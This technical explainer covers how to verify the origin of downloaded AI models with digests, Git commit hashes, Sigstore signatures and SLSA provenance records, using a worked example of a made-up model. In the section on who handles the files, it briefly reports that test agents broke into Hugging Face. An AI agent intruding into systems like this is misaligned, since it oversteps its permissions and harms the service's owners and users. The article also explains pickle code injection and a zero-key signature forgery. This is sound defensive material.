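# Verifying the Origin of Third-Party AI Models with Signed Records and Commit Hashes

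## Background: how models are downloaded, identified and signed

Checking the origin of an AI model means finding out, before anyone runs it, who released the files and whether they have changed since. Many organisations run models that somebody else trained, which they usually download by name from a hub, a public site that stores and distributes models. The *Models* page of Hugging Face, the best-known hub, showed 3,192,960 entries in autumn 2026. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models, lists Kaggle, ModelScope and the ONNX Model Zoo among the other hubs. Some organisations place an import gate between the hub and their own systems to admit, quarantine or reject each model before internal use. A gate that checks origin relies on tools that software developers have used for years.

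### An ordinary download

A developer downloads a model with one line of code containing its name in the form "author/model", such as `google-bert/bert-base-uncased`. Most models on Hugging Face require no account to download, and any member can publish one, according to *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*, a November 2026 article on the French technology site Clubic.

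The name doesn't include a version, so the library downloads the latest version on the repository's main branch by default, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. The library gets the current commit hash for "main" from the hub. This hash identifies one exact state of the repository, and the library downloads the files from that state into a folder named after the hash. According to a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, the function that downloads a whole repository looks up the hash only once, so an upload during the download should not leave the developer with files from two versions. Functions that download single files do not always work this way.

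A downloaded model is a directory of files, together called the model artifact. It contains the weights (the numbers that training produced), a configuration file describing the model's structure, a tokenizer that splits text into units, often a chat template that formats conversations, and sometimes Python code.

Importing a model is, for security purposes, a lot like installing a program, because some of these files can run code on the developer's machine. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects and long the usual format for weights, stores a list of instructions that the loading program carries out in order, including one that calls a function. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates the problem with a file that holds a short string and an inserted command to print a taunt. Loading the file prints the taunt and then returns the string intact. An attacker could insert a harmful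 command in the same way, and the model would still load and work. The newer safetensors format holds only arrays of numbers and their descriptions, and Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the company's Transformers library uses safetensors weights where a repository has them. Pickle files are still in use, however. Trail of Bits, a security company, makes a tool for checking them, and its *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes them as a pervasive problem. If the library does not already include a model's structure, the repository can also supply its own Python files, which run once the developer sets the option `trust_remote_code=True`.

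### Who handles the files

The publisher trains the model and uploads it. The hub stores the files and controls which ones a request for "author/model" returns, so anyone who takes over the hub's servers could in principle replace them. The hub's security and ownership can also change after an organisation comes to depend on it. OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and in September Nvidia announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026).

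Users often run a converted copy of a model made by someone other than its publisher. A model with 40 billion weights takes up about 80 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which few personal computers can hold in memory, but only about 20 gigabytes at 4 bits. Volunteers and small companies therefore make compressed ("quantized") copies and upload them under their own names. On the *Models* page, RecursiveSI's 40-billion-weight model flint had about 14,000 downloads, while a conversion of it by an account called Unsloth had about 178,000. In a 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derived models on the hub, behind Qwen (Alibaba's model family) and Google. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, the usual format for such copies, and the 198 that qualified came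 from only 61 publishers. Even if the original developer signs the full-size weights, most people who run models locally run a file that someone else made from them.

The importing organisation comes last and bears the consequences. It may not download from the hub directly, since many companies route downloads through an internal cache or a mirror. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, count two parties when a producer hands software straight to a user, three when there is a central registry in between, and four when there is also a mirror. A converter adds one more. The files could change at any of these points, and the user has to trust that they did not.

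Anyone importing a model therefore needs to know whether its bytes are the ones the intended publisher released. Running the model will not show this. In an October 2023 blog post, Google argued that inspecting a model cannot show whether someone has injected bad behaviour, much as it is hard to find malware by taking a finished program apart. Checking the name is not enough either, since attackers can register names that look like a well-known publisher's. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) call this the problem of model integrity and think it has had much less attention than the provenance of training data.

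### Hashes and digests

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, the most common choice for model files, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and the rest of the two digests look unrelated too. Nobody has published two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so in practice a digest identifies one exact sequence of bytes.

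An importer who knows the right digest can check a file from any source by computing the file's digest and comparing the two. Getting the right digest is harder, because if it is on the same web page as the file, anyone who can replace the file may be able to replace the digest too. Kalu and Davis make this point against relying on plain checksums, which confirm a file's content but not who published it.

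### Commits, branches and tags

Model repositories on Hugging Face use Git, the version-control system most programmers keep their source code in. A Git commit records the state of every file in a repository at one moment, along with the author, the date, a message and the hash of the previous commit. Git hashes all of this to produce the commit hash, a string of 40 hexadecimal characters. Changing one byte in any file, or anything in the earlier history, changes the hash.

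Model weights are usually too large for plain Git. Typical files are gigabytes in size and a few are terabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Xet* documentation. The hub therefore stores them separately and leaves a small pointer file in the repository. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* explains that the pointer contains the real file's SHA-256 digest and size. Because Git hashes the pointer, the commit hash indirectly fixes the weights.

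Hugging Face's *Downloading files* happens to contain a good illustration, the local copy of a small language model called EsperBERTo at two different commits. Shortened to eight characters, the identifiers are:

| Commit | README.md | pytorch_model.bin (weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 2439f60e | d7edf6bd | 403450e2 |
| bbc77c81 | 7cb18dc9 | 403450e2 |

Someone edited the description but not the weights between the two commits, which changed the commit hash. An importer who compares only commit hashes would see two versions of the model, and would have to compare the digest of each file to see that the 321 megabytes of weights are identical.

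A commit hash does not identify the repository's owner, because anyone can copy a repository with its whole history and upload it under another account without changing the hashes. A model usually has two repositories, with no link between them in Git, so it also matters which one a commit belongs to. A hub commit is a state of the repository that holds the finished model files. A source commit is a state of the code repository, often on GitHub, from which the publisher trained, converted or built the model.

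A 40-character commit hash is awkward to type, so Git lets people attach names to commits. A branch, such as "main", moves forward with each new upload. In the EsperBERTo copy, this branch is a 40-byte file called "main" that contains only a commit hash. People expect a tag, such as "v1.0", to stay on the same commit, but the owner, or a thief with the owner's password, can delete it and recreate it on a different one. A program that requests "main" on Monday and again on Tuesday may get different weights or code, even if the program's developer changed nothing.

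The remedy is pinning, which means requesting a model by its exact commit hash or digest. Rule *B615* in Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security mistakes, flags downloads of "main", of "v1.0.0" or with no version specified, and accepts only a commit. Hugging Face also advises pinning for models that include their own code, and its download function requires the full hash instead of the seven-character abbreviation that programmers often use. Pinning makes every later download match the first, but the importer needs evidence from the publisher to know whether the first was the right one.

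### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and shares the public key openly. To sign a file, the publisher computes its digest and transforms that digest with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature matches the file.

This example uses small numbers to show how the RSA signature scheme works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the digest of a model file is 4. To sign the file, the publisher raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, a user raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the file's digest. If somebody has altered the file, its digest will be some other number, such as 9, and the comparison will fail. An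 attacker would need the private key to sign the altered file. In this example the key is easy to find, because 33 is 3 times 11 and anyone can calculate the private key from those factors. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor in practice.

The signature is tied to the file's bytes, so it remains valid wherever the file is copied. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a file signed once and uploaded to two registries has identical signatures in both. An importer can therefore verify a file downloaded from a mirror, but cannot tell from the signature which site delivered it.

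The user still has to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given identity. For example, when someone opens their bank's website, the site presents a certificate that binds its public key to the bank's domain name, and the browser checks that an authority it trusts has signed the certificate.

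For software and models, the most developed system of this kind is Sigstore, an open-source project that lets publishers sign without having to guard a private key for years. As Meiklejohn and colleagues describe it, the publisher's computer first generates a fresh pair of keys. The publisher then logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account. The certificate lasts about ten minutes. Within that time the publisher signs the digest of the model, and never needs the private key again. Users later see a signer identity, such as release@example.org or the name of an automated build workflow, instead of an anonymous string of digits. Because the certificate will have expired long before most users check it, they also need a trusted timestamp showing that the publisher signed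 while it was valid.

### Transparency logs

In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued themselves certificates for domains they did not own, including google.com. Certificate Transparency, a system created in response, has authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs. These transparency logs are append-only and anyone can inspect them, so domain owners can look for certificates they never requested. Sigstore keeps a similar log of signing events.

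A user can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs to get AB and CD, and then hashes those two into a single value called the root. To show that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the hash AB. The user hashes C, hashes that together with D's hash to get CD, hashes AB and CD together, and checks that the result matches the published root. The proof stays short as the log grows, with about 20 hashes for a million entries and about 30 for a billion. In Sigstore, the publisher stores this proof next to the model, with the signature and the certificate.

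As Meiklejohn and colleagues point out, the log helps publishers detect signatures made with stolen accounts, because each one leaves a public entry that the real publisher can find. The log does not stop a thief from signing, and the publisher has to check it to find the entry.

### Signed records move from software to models

Kalu and Davis trace software signing to Microsoft's Authenticode, announced in 1996, and to Linux distributions such as Debian. Signed records of how software was made came later, with systems such as in-toto, which Torres-Arias and colleagues published in 2019. As *Agentic process evidence* (2026) summarises it, the people and machines behind each build step sign a record of that step, so that a user can check that the expected steps produced the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from 2021, grades how well a build system protects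 itself and describes its work in such records. Sigstore, which grew out of the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, made signing easier. The move to models dates from a Google post of October 2023, which proposed treating training as a build and datasets as dependencies so that both SLSA and Sigstore could apply. Google followed it in April 2024 with a white paper, *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024). After that came an open-source library for signing models, which Meiklejohn and colleagues described in 2025, and a common format, the OpenSSF Model Signing specification. By July 2026 Nvidia was signing the models in its catalogue this way, though *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that signatures still had to be checked manually on download.

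An origin record is a signed statement that links the digests of a model's files to a named repository and commit. An importer checks the signature and the signer's identity, then compares the digests in the record with those of the downloaded files.

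## What a signed origin record contains

An origin record is usually a small text file stored with the weights. It has four nested layers. The innermost is the manifest, which lists the model's files with a digest for each. An in-toto statement puts that list into a standard form and adds facts about where the files came from. A signed envelope holds the statement, and a bundle holds the envelope together with everything a user needs to check the signature.

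Suppose a company called example-lab releases heron-8b, a language model with 8 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 16 GB, which the company splits into four files. The company, the model, and the eight-character digests and commit hashes in this example are all made up.

| File | Size | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|---|
| model-00001-of-00004.safetensors | 4 GB | 9c41e7b2 |
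| model-00002-of-00004.safetensors | 4 GB | 1f8ad306 |
| model-00003-of-00004.safetensors | 4 GB | e25b90c4 |
| model-00004-of-00004.safetensors | 4 GB | 70d3fa18 |
| config.json | 1 KB | 5ae6c12f |
| tokenizer.json | 9 MB | b8047d9e |
| chat_template.jinja | 4 KB | 3d916fa0 |

### The manifest

The signing program reads every file and computes its digest, so the manifest of heron-8b is the table above without the sizes.

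Example-lab could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix signed files from different versions. Someone who combined last month's chat template with this month's weights would have seven valid signatures and a model that example-lab never released. Signing a single archive of all the files prevents this, but users who need only some of the files must then download and hash the whole archive. With a signed manifest, users can check only the files they load and still know that the files belong together. Red Hat tested a signed manifest on IBM's Granite model with two billion weights. After they deleted the configuration file, the check failed even though the weights had not changed.

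Hashing a large file takes a while, so the program can also split it into chunks, 1 GB each by default. Meiklejohn and colleagues explain that the program hashes each chunk and then hashes the list of results. The final hash identifies the file just as well, but it differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so whoever checks the record has to use the same method as the signer.

The signer also decides which files to include. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the standard signing program leaves out Git's own files by default, so the signature does not cover the repository's history. A signer can exclude other files too, such as the README in an example from Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation. A README isn't loaded with the model, but other excluded files might be, so an importer should check what the signer left out.

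### The statement

The manifest needs a format that other programs can read. Most signing tools use the one from in-toto, the project for recording build steps. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields:

- `_type` identifies the version of the format.
- `subject` lists the files the statement is about, each with one or more digests and an optional name.
- `predicateType` identifies what sort of information follows.
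- `predicate` holds that information.

The same outer format works for a plain file list, a description of a build, or a set of test results, and a program can check `predicateType` to see which one it has.

Programs match subjects by digest alone, so a statement still applies to a weight file after someone renames it. If an entry has digests from several hash functions, a match on any one of them is enough, so listing a strong function does not protect an importer who also accepts a weak one. Under the specification, it is up to the producer and consumer to agree on which functions are acceptable.

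### The envelope and the bundle

The signing program puts the statement into a DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) envelope, along with a label for the statement's type and the signature. The signature covers both the label and the statement, so an attacker cannta take a signed statement of one type and present it as another. Because the signature covers exact bytes, the program has to write the manifest in a fixed order and layout before signing. Otherwise two programs could list the same seven files differently and get different results when checking the signature.

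The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, shows whose signature it is, which the envelope alone does not. With Sigstore's own signing method, the bundle contains the signer's certificate and the transparency log entry, with its timestamp and proof that the entry is in the log. According to Red Hat, if the publisher signs in a more traditional way, the bundle holds only a public key or a chain of certificates. The signing program saves the bundle as a separate file, usually `model.sig`, so signing leaves the weights unchanged and works with any file format.

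### Signing without a permanent key

Sigstore calls its method "keyless", although it does use a key for a few minutes. The previous section described how a person signs this way by logging in with an existing account. If an automated workflow signs heron-8b, the platform it runs on takes the place of the login:

1. The platform gives the workflow an identity token, a short signed message that names the workflow.
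2. The signing program signs the identity with its new private key, to prove that it holds that key, and sends the token, the public key and this proof to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks them and returns the ten-minute certificate.
4. The program signs the statement and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds an entry and returns its timestamp and the proof of inclusion, which the program writes into the bundle.

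An importer who checks the bundle months later has to know which identity to expect and which login service should have authenticated it. For the Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* instructions specify the address granite.preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service. The importer's program also checks that the log's timestamp falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period.

This makes the log's clock important. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that the log's operator could fairly easily fake a timestamp over a short period, though not over a long one. To make this harder, Rekor signs its timestamps together with the state of the log, which leaves evidence if the clock later changes.

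Publishers can also sign with a key that they keep for years, but they have to guard it the whole time because a thief who copies it can sign anything. According to Sigstore's documentation, publishers also have to re-sign every file before the old certificate expires, and revocation (telling all users to stop trusting a key) does not work well at scale. Signatures made with such a key are usually not recorded in a public log, so the publisher has nowhere to look for signatures made by a thief.

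Keyless signing does not stop an attacker who takes over the account or workflow used to sign, and it depends on several outside services, although organisations can run private copies of Fulcio and Rekor. A company with a security team and hardware for storing keys may reasonably prefer to manage its own keys. For most publishers, keyless signing seems the better choice. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing program, recommends it as the default.

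### File signatures and build records

People often use "signed model" for two different things. One is a signature that ties files to a signer, and the other is a signed account of how the files came about. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an industry group under the standards body OASIS, separates them by the claim that each makes:

- An integrity claim gives the model's digest, as in "the digest of heron-8b is c6f2185d".
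- A provenance claim gives the process and the inputs, as in "this workflow built heron-8b from this code".
- A property claim gives some other fact, such as heron-8b's score on a benchmark.

Each claim also names the identity that makes it. A user first decides whether to trust that identity, then checks the signature, and only then believes the claim. A trusted publisher can still sign a false claim. According to the paper, users will trust that publisher less once they find out, but a false claim about a training run on private machines is hard to detect.

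The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format makes integrity claims. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes a list of files with their hashes, a signature over the whole list, and an optional section for annotations that the tools did not yet support. Descriptions of the layout differ. The README of Sigstore's signing program has one subject per file, whereas its library documentation puts the file list in the predicate. In the GitHub discussion *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, the user ralphbean describes the subject as the model's root hash, a single digest computed from the whole list. In all of these layouts, the signature covers every listed file, and there is no field for a repository or a commit.

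For provenance claims there is SLSA, whose provenance format is another type of in-toto predicate. The table compares the two.

| Information | OMS signature | SLSA provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Files | All files that the signer included | The outputs of the build |
| Repository | No field | Usually in `externalParameters` |
| Commit | No field | `gitCommit`, inside `resolvedDependencies` |
| Build process | No field | `buildType` |
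| Build platform | No field | `builder.id` |

SLSA requires `buildType`, `externalParameters` and `builder.id` but not `resolvedDependencies`, which lists what the build fetched. In SLSA's example, `externalParameters` holds a repository and the branch "main", and the commit appears only in `resolvedDependencies`. A record can therefore follow the specification and carry a valid signature without naming a commit. An organisation that wants the commit recorded has to require it separately.

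The field names inside `externalParameters` also vary, because SLSA lets each build type define them. SLSA's example uses `repository`, while GitLab's *SLSA provenance specification* uses `source`. An import gate needs to handle the layout for every platform whose records it accepts.

An OMS signature can also identify a source commit through its certificate. When an automated workflow signs through Sigstore, its platform can include the code repository and commit in the identity token, and Fulcio copies them into the certificate. A program that reads only the statement will miss the commit.

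Developers disagree about whether to combine the two. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add information such as training data sources and hardware to the OMS format. In the thread *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues for keeping each claim in its own signed statement. A model accumulates records signed by different parties as it moves from its publisher to a hub and then to a company, and some layouts append them all to one file. If the publisher's signature covered that file, adding the first security scan would invalidate the signature. With separate records, someone can delete one unnoticed, so the importer has to require the records it needs. An import gate has to do that anyway, so the case for separate statements seems stronger.

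### Hub commits and source commits

Heron-8b has a source commit and a hub commit, so "the commit" could mean either. The source commit, 4be09d71 in example-lab/heron-train, identifies the training scripts and settings. It contains no weights, and running the same code again would probably not produce byte-identical weights. The hub commit, a83f5c20 in example-lab/heron-8b, identifies the exact files that users download but doesn't record how example-lab made them.

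Developers pin a model by its hub commit, because the download function accepts that hash, but the `gitCommit` in a build record is normally the source commit. A policy that requires "a record with the commit" should specify which one it means, and a program that expects the two to match will reject every legitimate model. The policy should also require the repository's name, since a copied repository keeps the same hashes.

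Publishers also cannot easily put the hub commit's hash into a record stored with the model, because the hash depends on every file in the commit, including the record. Writing the hash into the record would change the hash. The publisher could upload the files first, sign a record naming that commit and add the record in a second commit, but users would then see two commits for one release.

The hub could instead sign a statement about each commit it receives. SLSA's *Source* specification describes something like this for code hosts, but Hugging Face had no such feature for models when ralphbean wrote the proposal. Importers can also record what they downloaded. SLSA's *Dependency provenance* format for these records has fields for the registry, name, version and digest but none for a commit, so the hub commit would have to go in the version field.

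### How a commit hash covers 16 GB of weights

Git identifies a file by hashing the word "blob", the file's length and its contents. It uses SHA-1, an older hash function that outputs 160 bits, written as 40 hexadecimal characters. For a file that contains "hello" and a line break, Git hashes "blob 6", a zero byte and those six characters, and the result begins ce013625.

Weights take a detour, because the hub keeps large files outside Git. For the first weight file of heron-8b, the calculation runs as follows:

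1. The uploading program computes the SHA-256 digest of the 4 GB file, 9c41e7b2.
2. The program writes a pointer file with three lines of text, which are the version of the pointer format, the digest and the file's size. With a full-length digest this comes to 135 bytes.
3. Git hashes the pointer file with SHA-1, as it would any other small file.
4. Git lists the names of all the files in the directory with their SHA-1 hashes, and hashes the list.
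5. Git writes a short text with the hash of that list, the hash of the previous commit, the author, the dates and the message. The SHA-1 hash of this text is the hub commit, a83f5c20.

The commit hash depends on every weight, but it protects users only if their software hashes the downloaded weights and compares the result with the hash in the pointer.

Hugging Face's download guide shows both hash functions in use. Its example is a local copy of EsperBERTo, the small model from the previous section, in which each file's name is its hash. The weights file has a 64-character name, the length of a SHA-256 hash, and the README has a 40-character name, the length of a SHA-1 hash.

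SHA-1 is no longer fully secure. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Their method requires the attacker to create both files, so no one can use it to forge a replacement for a file that an honest publisher has already committed. A malicious contributor could still try to create a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash. Git now detects the known methods, and newer versions can use SHA-256 throughout, but Hugging Face still uses SHA-1.

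Pointers protect the large weight files with SHA-256 digests. Small files such as the configuration, the chat template and any Python code are stored directly in Git, so the hub commit covers them only with SHA-1. These include the files most likely to run code on the user's machine. A signed manifest normally lists SHA-256 digests for them, which is a good reason to check it even after pinning the hub commit. The source commit in a build record is usually a SHA-1 hash too, as in SLSA's example, and the importer has no second digest for the source.

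Pointers can also cause a confusing verification failure. A developer who copies the hub repository with Git, but without its extension for large files, gets 135-byte pointers instead of the weights, and these will not match the manifest. IBM therefore instructs users to fetch the real weight files before checking the signature.

### Who writes the record

Any employee of example-lab could write a text file stating that heron-8b came from commit 4be09d71 and sign it. The signature would show who made the statement but not whether it was true. The employee might have built the model from a modified copy of the code or pasted in the wrong commit hash.

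Alternatively, the platform that runs the build can write the record itself. It can record which commit it fetched and which files the build produced, and the employee can't edit the result. SLSA's *Build* specification grades records by how well they achieve this.

| Level | Who writes and signs the record | What it takes to forge one |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No record | Nothing |
| L1 | The build platform generates it, possibly without a signature | Editing a text file |
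| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs it | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| L3 | As L2, on a platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Exploiting a flaw in the platform that is beyond most attackers |

At L2, malicious code in a training script might find the signing key and use it to sign a false record. An L3 platform keeps the key where the script cannot reach it and prevents builds from interfering with one another.

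An L1 record still helps catch honest mistakes. If example-lab builds from a commit that exists only on somebody's laptop, the record will list a commit that is missing from the public repository, and anyone who compares the two will notice.

The record does not include its SLSA level, so the importer works it out from `builder.id`, which identifies the build platform, and from what the importer knows about that platform. SLSA also requires the importer to accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. For example, the importer would accept GitHub's signature for builds on GitHub's service but not for builds on Google's.

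These levels fit ordinary software better than large models. A software project can usually build on GitHub's servers, so the record comes from an outside company. A developer of large models often trains for weeks on its own machines, which makes it both the publisher and the build platform. SLSA counts the people and hardware behind a platform as part of what the user has to trust, so the user of such a model still has to trust the publisher. The record is far from independent confirmation, but it makes it harder for a single employee to release a tampered model.

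A developer could train a model privately, then run a short job on a public platform to convert the weights and upload them. The platform would issue a genuine record, but the source commit in that record would identify the conversion script, not the training code. An importer has to check the repository and `buildType` to see which step the record covers.

Tools for signing files are further along than tools for recording how a model was trained. According to the model-signing README, a separate project generates SLSA records for models on GitHub Actions and Google Cloud. Sigstore's announcement of version 1.0 described trusted provenance for machine-learning workflows as a future step.

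### The finished record for heron-8b

In the example, example-lab uses a hosted platform at L2. The platform fetches commit 4be09d71 from example-lab/heron-train, runs the training workflow and computes the digests of the seven files. It then writes the statement and signs it through Sigstore. The finished record looks like this, with plain descriptions in place of the long identifiers that a real one would contain:

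| Layer | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | `subject` | Seven files with their digests, from 9c41e7b2 to 3d916fa0 |
| Statement | `predicateType` | SLSA provenance, version 1 |
| Statement | `buildType` | The platform's standard workflow |
| Statement | `externalParameters` | Repository example-lab/heron-train, branch "release" |
| Statement | `resolvedDependencies` | example-lab/heron-train, `gitCommit` 4be09d71 |
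| Statement | `builder.id` | The platform's hosted machines |
| Envelope | Signature | Made with a key that existed for a few minutes |
| Bundle | Certificate | The release workflow in example-lab/heron-train, valid from 14:02 to 14:12 |
| Bundle | Log entry | Timestamp 14:03, with proof of inclusion |

The manifest has no separate row because it is in the `subject` field. The record does not list the training data, which SLSA permits because it requires only a best effort to list all dependencies.

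Example-lab uploads the seven files and the record together, which creates hub commit a83f5c20. It may also add an OMS signature, which would put a second small signed file beside the weights. The record doesn't contain the hub commit, but the importer can connect the two by matching digests. The digest 9c41e7b2 appears in both the pointer file at a83f5c20 and the record's `subject` field. The record also gives the source commit, 4be09d71. This works only if the record uses ordinary SHA-256 digests of whole files. If the signer hashed the weights in chunks, the importer would have to download them before comparing anything.

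Suppose a volunteer compresses heron-8b to 4 bits per weight and uploads the result. Every digest of the weights changes, so example-lab's record does not apply to the new files. The volunteer could sign a new record that lists among its dependencies the conversion script's repository and commit and the original weights (9c41e7b2 and the rest). An importer could then follow the volunteer's record back to example-lab's. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this signature chaining and places it at the second of its three maturity levels, above simple file signing. It works only if everyone in the chain signs.

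## What a valid record proves and what it leaves open

Suppose an importer downloads heron-8b and every check on its origin record succeeds. The importer can then reason as follows:

1. The digests of the seven downloaded files match those in the record, so the importer has the files that the signer listed. This assumes that nobody can make a different file with the same SHA-256 digest, and that the importer's software will load only the files it hashed.
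2. The signature verifies with the public key in the certificate, so whoever held the matching private key signed this exact record. This assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the private key, and that the checking program does the arithmetic correctly.
3. The certificate ties the key to the release workflow in example-lab/heron-train, so somebody presented that workflow's credential to get it. This assumes that Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, and the platform that issued the workflow's identity token are both honest.
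4. The log proof holds and the timestamp, 14:03, falls within the certificate's ten minutes, so the signing happened in time and left a public entry. This assumes that the log's operator does not backdate entries or show different logs to different people.
5. The workflow is the one the importer expected. This assumes that the importer learned the right name from a source that an attacker does not control.
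6. Therefore somebody used the credential of example-lab's release workflow to state that these seven files came from commit 4be09d71 in example-lab/heron-train.

Most importers want to know whether the files really came from that commit, which a valid record alone doesn't prove. They also have to assume that nobody stole the credential and that the signer told the truth, since no calculation can confirm either.

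The reasoning also applies only to the files as they were when checked. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* points out that a serving platform may verify a model once at startup and then leave it on a disk volume shared with neighbouring programs. One of those programs could later change the weights.

Verifiers must also trust Fulcio and the log. In 2021 five keyholders signed Sigstore's root of trust, the starting point for recognising its services, according to Nesbitt's *Signing is for the bad days* (2026). If intruders took over Fulcio, they could issue themselves a certificate for example-lab's workflow, as the DigiNotar intruders did for google.com. They would still need a log entry, so example-lab could discover the forgery, but possibly only after importers had accepted the model.

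### Whether the algorithms still hold

Finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest takes about 2^128 attempts, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*. A machine making a billion billion attempts per second would need roughly ten trillion years. Replacing a file that example-lab has already signed with another that has the same digest is even harder, because the attacker can vary only one of the two inputs.

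Sigstore signs with ECDSA on the 256-bit elliptic curve P-256 by default, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues. Its security depends on nobody being able to work out a private key from the public key. AI weakened confidence in assumptions of this kind in the second half of 2026.

Most of the published results do not concern origin records. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Origin records use neither. On 30 November Anthropic published results about structured lattices, the mathematics behind the newer US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An independent panel of cryptographers judged that the published attack falls far short of breaking those standards, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. Sigstore's default signatures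 do not use lattices.

An undisclosed discovery is more of a concern. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, but said that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, are unaffected because they use different mathematics. This suggests that the weaknesses are in the older public-key methods, RSA and elliptic curves, which would include P-256, but that is a guess. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* describes the significance of the findings as unclear. US agencies said the advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

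SHA-256 looks safer because one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, SLH-DSA, is built almost entirely from hashing and can use SHA-256. A serious weakness in SHA-256 would probably have affected SLH-DSA too.

If somebody could compute P-256 private keys from public keys, they could recover the one-use key behind any Sigstore certificate, since certificates are public. A new signature would still need a timestamp from within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. The attacker would therefore have to forge the log's signature too, which the same technique might allow.

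The US National Security Agency has told operators of national security systems to list where they use cryptography, including code signing, and to re-sign software with newer algorithms. Re-signing a model takes little work because only the small signature file changes, but a publisher that has shut down will not do it. An importer who has already checked such a publisher's model can keep its SHA-256 digests and compare later copies against them.

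A programming mistake can break a signature system while the mathematics remains sound. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026 by a software security company, describes a flaw in how Sigstore handled Ed25519, another signature scheme. An Ed25519 signature has two halves, R and S, and a checker accepts it if

S·B = R + h·A

where B is a fixed point on a curve, A is the public key and h is a number computed from the message. Sigstore accepted the curve's zero point as a public key. With A at zero, h·A is zero for every message, so a signature with both halves set to zero is valid for any file.

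An attacker with one stolen login token could get a certificate for this key and a timestamp for the zero signature. The timestamp covers the signature, not the file, and the signature never changes, so the attacker could reuse the timestamp for new files indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed their Go, Rust and Python libraries that day. The model-signing program uses the Python library, so importers should make sure they have the updated version.

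### Which threats the record stops

The table assumes that the algorithms and Sigstore work as intended.

| Threat | Effect of checking the record | Condition or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The hub or a mirror alters files | Stops it | The importer rejects models without a record |
| A thief uses a stolen upload token | Stops it | The publisher signs with a separate credential |
| A thief uses a stolen signing credential | Misses it at import; the log reveals it later | The publisher watches the log |
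| A lookalike publisher | Stops it | The importer specifies the signer identity |
| A poisoned training run | Misses it | The record may help to trace affected models |
| A backdoor from the real publisher | Misses it | The signature remains as evidence |
| An unsafe file format | Misses it | The importer scans or refuses such files |
| An old signed version | Misses it | The importer checks the version |
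| Another model from the same signer | Misses it | The importer checks the model's name |
| A source commit the owners never accepted | Misses it | The importer checks the branch |

Signing works best against tampering. If an intruder at the hub swaps one of heron-8b's weight files, the file's digest no longer matches the signed one, and the intruder cannot sign a new record as example-lab. But the intruder can delete the record, so a missing record has to count as a failure. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could verify signatures themselves and mark models as verified. This would be convenient, but an intruder who controls the hub could also control the mark, so an importer worried about the hub has to run the check independently.

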